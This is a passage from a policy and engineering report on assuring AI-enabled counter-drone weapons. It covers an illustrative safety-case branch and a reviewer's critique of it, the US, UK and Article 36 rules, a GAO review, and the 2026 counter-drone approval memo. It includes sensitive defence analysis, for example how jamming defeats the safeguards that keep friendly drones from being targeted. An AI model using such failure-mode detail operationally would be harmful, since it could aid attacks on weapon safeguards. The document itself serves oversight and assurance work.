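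AMLAS is also meant for models that learn from labelled examples before use. It suits the post and camera models, but not the network-defence agent, which learned by reinforcement. Its running example is a self-driving car detecting pedestrians, who are not trying to deceive it, so developers using AMLAS for the base would have to add the threat model to the requirements, the data and the verification tests.

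### One branch and a reviewer's attack on it

The branch below supports the claim that the base fires at a friendly surveillance drone on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000. The claim applies under the operating conditions and threat model given earlier, with the retrained post model and the rule that a drone that loses contact stays on record as friendly. The argument is that the base would fire at a friendly drone only if four safeguards all failed on the same flight. All the numbers are illustrative.

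| Narrower claim | Evidence | Estimated failure rate | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone keeps its radio link | 10 losses in 500 flights | 1 in 50 | Nobody was jamming the radio |
| If it loses the link, its record still protects it | Proof of the launcher's rule; 3 lapses in 60 staged losses | 1 in 20 | The protection has a time limit |
| The models do not label it an attack drone | 10 errors in 200 new recordings | 1 in 20 | The recordings come from only eight days |
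| The operator rejects a wrong recommendation | 3 misses in 30 planted errors | 1 in 10 | She had one track at a time |

The supplier multiplies the four rates and gets 1 in 200,000, far better than the claim requires.

A reviewer might first consider the sample sizes. At 95 per cent confidence for each, the true error rate could be as high as about 8 per cent given ten errors in 200 recordings, and the true miss rate as high as about 24 per cent given three misses in 30. Substituting those rates gives roughly 1 in 50,000, so the claim still holds.

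It holds up much less well when the reviewer questions the multiplication, which assumes that a failure of one safeguard does not make the others more likely to fail. Suppose the enemy jams the drone's radio band during an attack by five drones. The drone certainly loses its link. In half of such cases, the jamming lasts long enough for the record's protection to lapse. The jamming also locks saturation mode off, so the operator has to judge several tracks within seconds, and she misses 60 per cent of wrong recommendations instead of 24. The rate for such a flight is 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.024, or about 1 in 40.

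The operating conditions allow for jamming on one band, so the case has to cover this attack. But if only 1 flight in 100 takes place during such an attack, the average over all flights is still about 1 in 4,000, and the claim as written is true. The reviewer should therefore ask for a separate claim about flights during these attacks.

The proof also has a false premise. It is correct only for still air, but the operating conditions allow wind of up to 12 metres a second. The circle that the launcher's rule protects grows at the drone's top speed of 30 metres a second, so its radius after 35 seconds is 1,050 metres. With the strongest permitted wind behind it, the drone could by then be 1,470 metres from its last position.

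Finally, the reviewer would ask for the matching branch on attack drones, tested with the same settings. Otherwise, a supplier could pass this branch with a cautious launcher and the attack-drone branch with an aggressive one, although the base can have only one at a time.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 approach, call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater" and want the case to record each one with its answer. To answer the doubts here, the engineers could widen the circle and rerun the proof, testers could measure the operator with five tracks, and the commander could land the surveillance drones whenever jamming begins. If a doubt has no answer, either a named person has to accept it in writing or the official has to restrict the system's use.

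### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American weapons directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define the phrase. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. Some related requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or ask the operator for input. Its display must show the system's status and be easy for trained operators to understand.

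The Department of Defense applies its testing duties to semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons alike, whichever route it uses to buy them.

- Tests must be realistic, assume an enemy who adapts, and include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour.
- Testers must repeatedly check whether the weapon survives cyber-attack.
- For systems that use AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data.
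- After later changes, they must check that critical safety features still work. A change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

A new rule at the base for locking saturation mode off would be a change of that last kind. The directive also makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it contains no thresholds.

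#### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second. Before fielding, the reviewing officials verify that tests have shown humans exercising judgement in practice, that a monitoring regime is in place, and that lawyers have completed their review.

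The directive exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, vehicles or vessels against urgent or saturation attacks, and select only materiel (equipment rather than people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again selecting only materiel
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

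The second exemption fits the base's saturation mode almost exactly, so this mode, in which the launcher chooses its own targets, would probably not need senior approval. The directive treats such weapons less strictly, perhaps because they have a long record, but that record includes the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft.

The exemption does not remove the duties to test the launcher, train its operators and review its legality. Officials should document why the exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding. A reviewer could challenge that justification, because an operator-supervised weapon has to let the operator stop an engagement in time. In the earlier timing example, the operator's stop command came half a second too late to prevent the first shot, so it is doubtful whether the exemption should apply.

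A previously approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The directive does not define "substantially", so the officials have to judge whether a retrained model qualifies. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing duties.

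#### A system that spans all three kinds of asset

The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms, so it covers only the launcher. It has no clause for a weapon that depends on excluded systems.

An assessor can still examine the other assets through the requirements on the launcher. The launcher has to be robust against failures, including those caused by degraded communications. If the agent can cut the link that identifies a friendly drone, a realistic test of the launcher has to include the agent. This is a reasonable interpretation of the directive, but the agent's supplier could reply that it has no such duty under it. The programme office should therefore write the duty into the contract.

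According to Just Security, this difficulty will probably grow because individual weapons may become parts of a larger network of platforms, while the definitions still describe single weapons.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House memorandum's 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update. Just Security described it as pending in late July. Reports from November and December on counter-drone approvals and the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, discussed below, do not mention a new text. The Pentagon could have issued one without disclosing it publicly, as NDTV reported it did with the targeting doctrine it revised in April. Assessors should ask the policy office which version is in force and work from the 2023 text unless the office produces a newer one.

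The changes are therefore unknown too, but the memorandum requires the update to fit a policy that AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness to include maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. A case for the base holds only inside those conditions, so a revision that adopted this definition could require evidence about thicker fog or more attackers than the base now allows for.

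The policy also says that no company should be able to disable or materially modify a system without the government's approval. A supplier would then need approval to install a retrained model, but also to withdraw a faulty one. The memorandum calls for annual reviews of the directive, so a long programme may face different rules before fielding than it did before development. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

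Congress may add its own rules. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but that approval does not make them law.

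### British policy and the legal review of weapons

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, from office software to weapons, throughout a system's life. Each major defence organisation has to name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Under this policy, the network-defence agent would need its own assurance. Because the rules apply to both payroll programs and missiles, they have to be general, and the people who write each assurance case still have to choose the error rates.

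Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its directive requires it to conduct a legal review before acquiring or modifying an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

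| Rule | Network-defence agent | Sensor posts and surveillance drones | Launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Excluded | Excluded | Covered, probably without senior review |
| JSP 936 | Covered | Covered | Covered as part of a system that uses AI |
| Article 36 | Probably not a weapon | Relevant to the launcher's review | Covered |

Legality and safety are separate questions. A launcher that often destroys its own side's drones may be lawful, and a highly accurate weapon may be illegal because of the injuries it causes. But lawyers need some of the same evidence as engineers, such as error rates for each condition, to judge whether the launcher can distinguish attack drones from civilian aircraft.

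Article 36 leaves the review to the state itself, which does not have to publish the result. It also does not specify how much a model may change before lawyers have to review it again. If engineers retrain a model every few months, the lawyers could approve a set of limits, such as a maximum error rate on civilian aircraft in each kind of weather, and require a new review only if a version exceeds those limits or the weapon gets a new use.

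### The October 2026 review of ten projects

*Artificial Intelligence*, a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies its "responsible AI" policy. The policy rests on six tenets from a 2021 memorandum, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. GAO surveyed officials in ten parts of the department about one project each.

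| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks of operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who said project requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Planned department-wide efforts still incomplete in April 2026 | 29 of 64 |
| Filled posts in the responsible-AI division in February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

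The first three figures come from *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report carried by KJZZ, and the last two come from Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The department's working council on the subject also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that time.

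The first figure is easy to misread, because identifying risks is part of a team's job and the other four projects may be more worrying. The answers about monitoring matter more for assurance, because no case for a learned component can remain valid for long without monitoring. However, "don't know" does not mean "no", and some of the projects were at an early stage.

The survey covers 10 of the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February, or fewer than 3 per cent. GAO selected them, so the results cannot be generalised to the whole department. The answers are self-reported, and alignment with the tenets does not show whether a weapon is safe. The review's director told NPR that the tenets are guidance from a memorandum, not binding instructions. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that a majority reported at least first steps towards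 applying the tenets.

The staffing figures are more reliable because they are simple counts. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

### The counter-drone memo

While GAO was finishing its review, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approvals for systems like the base's. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he signed a memo on counter-drone weapons on 28 September, and that a spokesperson for the task force in charge said it would not accept slow bureaucracy in the face of a fast threat. ExecutiveGov describes the memo's main terms.

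- If another service or federal agency has already approved a component, configuration, use or test result, officials must use its documents to speed up their own approval. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
- Where tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while longer-term paperwork continues.
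- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay beside the risk of use. A refusal needs a signed explanation, and a request that gets no answer for 30 days goes to the Secretary's front office.
- Lawyers should finish a weapon's review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, do not face an extensive review.

Under a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, found that the correction mainly concerned lawyers. It removed both the references to a deputy general counsel for uncrewed systems and a line about that lawyer helping to coordinate fielding reviews. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's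 legal adviser.

Reusing approvals makes sense for much of the base. If another unit has shown that the launcher's handwritten rule keeps it from firing towards a barracks, repeating the proof would waste time. But if that unit has no network-defence agent, its safety reviewers would have had no reason to consider a cut link. An official here might see the same launcher and the same use, and conclude that nothing material has changed. Anyone who reuses an approval should therefore compare what the weapon is connected to, as well as the weapon itself.

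The lighter legal review for sensors creates a similar gap. A sensor post is not a weapon, but its labels affect what the launcher fires at, so the launcher's review has to take them into account. The 10-day limit starts only when the lawyers have the information they need, so it is less strict than it looks. Lawyers should state in advance that this information includes error rates by condition, or they may have to argue about it after the 10 days have begun.

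### Speed and oversight

The case for speed is strongest where troops already face attack. Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, and unidentified drones have repeatedly flown over American bases. Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly is a greater risk to the country than imperfectly aligned AI. Kapusta and colleagues want more rigorous assurance but agree that repeated tests and separate sign-offs waste time.

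This evidence shows that drones are dangerous and that some paperwork is redundant, but not how many people died because an approval was late. The drone attack that killed six soldiers in Kuwait does not establish that late approvals cause deaths, since the Army's review found that radar had missed the drone. The memo's records of delays and refusals could show how often an attack hit a site whose request was still waiting. For a fair comparison, the task force would also have to record unintended engagements by weapons that officials approved quickly.

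Critics who think oversight is falling behind can point to GAO's staffing counts and the cuts to the operational testing office described earlier. Briseño (2026) reported in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials in September, saying that the department had put adoption ahead of governance and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations. The letter is evidence of concern in Congress but does not establish that weak governance caused any particular error.

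Meanwhile, spending has grown. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget request was the first to list autonomy separately, at $13.4 billion. Having three people in a division meant for ten is better evidence of weak oversight than a large budget is, because some of the money could pay for testing.

The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command would add to the work. Its planners intend to name a commander for the President to nominate by 7 January 2027. Vincent lists milestones for guidance, careers, legal authorities and leadership, but none for testing or weapons approval. Creating the command requires legislation, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress is doubtful. The planners say Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

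The 2023 version of the directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing and legal review. It gives other combatant commanders duties only for planning and use. If the new command bought its own weapons, somebody would have to make it responsible for testing and legal review too.

#### Comparing the two risks

Both sides could accept the same calculation and disagree about one number in it. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose another 60 days of testing would keep the launcher out of use, and the base expects three attacks in that time. An attack kills 0.6 people on average without the launcher and 0.2 with it, so waiting adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 expected deaths. In the same period, 30 helicopters carrying five people each will pass the base. If the launcher has a chance p of shooting down each helicopter, using it early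 adds 30 × 5 × p = 150p expected deaths.

Early use and waiting lead to the same number of expected deaths when p is 0.008, or 1 in 125. Early use saves lives only if p is lower than that. If nobody has tested the launcher near helicopters, neither side knows whether it is. Showing that p is below 0.008 with 95 per cent confidence would take 373 independent trials without a failure, or about 37 days at ten a day. Waiting for those results would lead to about 0.75 expected deaths.

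An interim approval can avoid much of this choice. The official could let the base use the launcher at once, under conditions such as these:

- The launcher locks whenever a helicopter is within range, and testers have checked the lock.
- Saturation mode works only while every friendly aircraft is on the ground.
- Any recommendation to fire at a friendly aircraft suspends the approval until engineers find the cause.
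- The approval expires after 30 days unless the team has finished the tests listed in it.

These conditions leave the base less protected while helicopters are nearby, so the commander has to plan flights around likely attacks. The expiry date also works only if the responsible official enforces it. If the tests are late and the crew has come to depend on the launcher, that official will be under pressure to renew the approval without the tests. Under the counter-drone memo, an official who refuses approval has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force, but the reported terms include no similar requirement for an official who grants it.
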